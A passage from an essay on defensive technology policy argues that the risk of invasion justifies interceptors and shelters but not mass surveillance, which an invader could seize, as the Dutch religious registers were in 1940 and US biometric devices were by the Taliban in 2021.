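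Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different products. The danger of conquest is a good reason to build interceptors, shelters, and power supplies that keep working after an attack. Tracking every car in Ohio would do almost nothing to stop an invasion, so the danger of conquest is a poor reason to do it. Attack drones are the hardest case because a country may need them to survive, yet they are easy to sell and misuse. Someone could accept Ukraine's use of them without wanting investors to promote them everywhere as d/acc.

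A threatened country has another reason to be careful about surveillance, because an invader could use the data if the country's defense fails. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept population registers that included people's religion. The Germans used them to find Jews after conquering the country in 1940, and in 1943 members of the Dutch resistance bombed the Amsterdam registry to destroy its records. In 2021 the Taliban captured devices that American forces had used to identify Afghans by their fingerprints, irises and faces. An invader would gain little from capturing interceptor drones that Russia's jets can already outrun, but it could immediately start searching a national license plate database.
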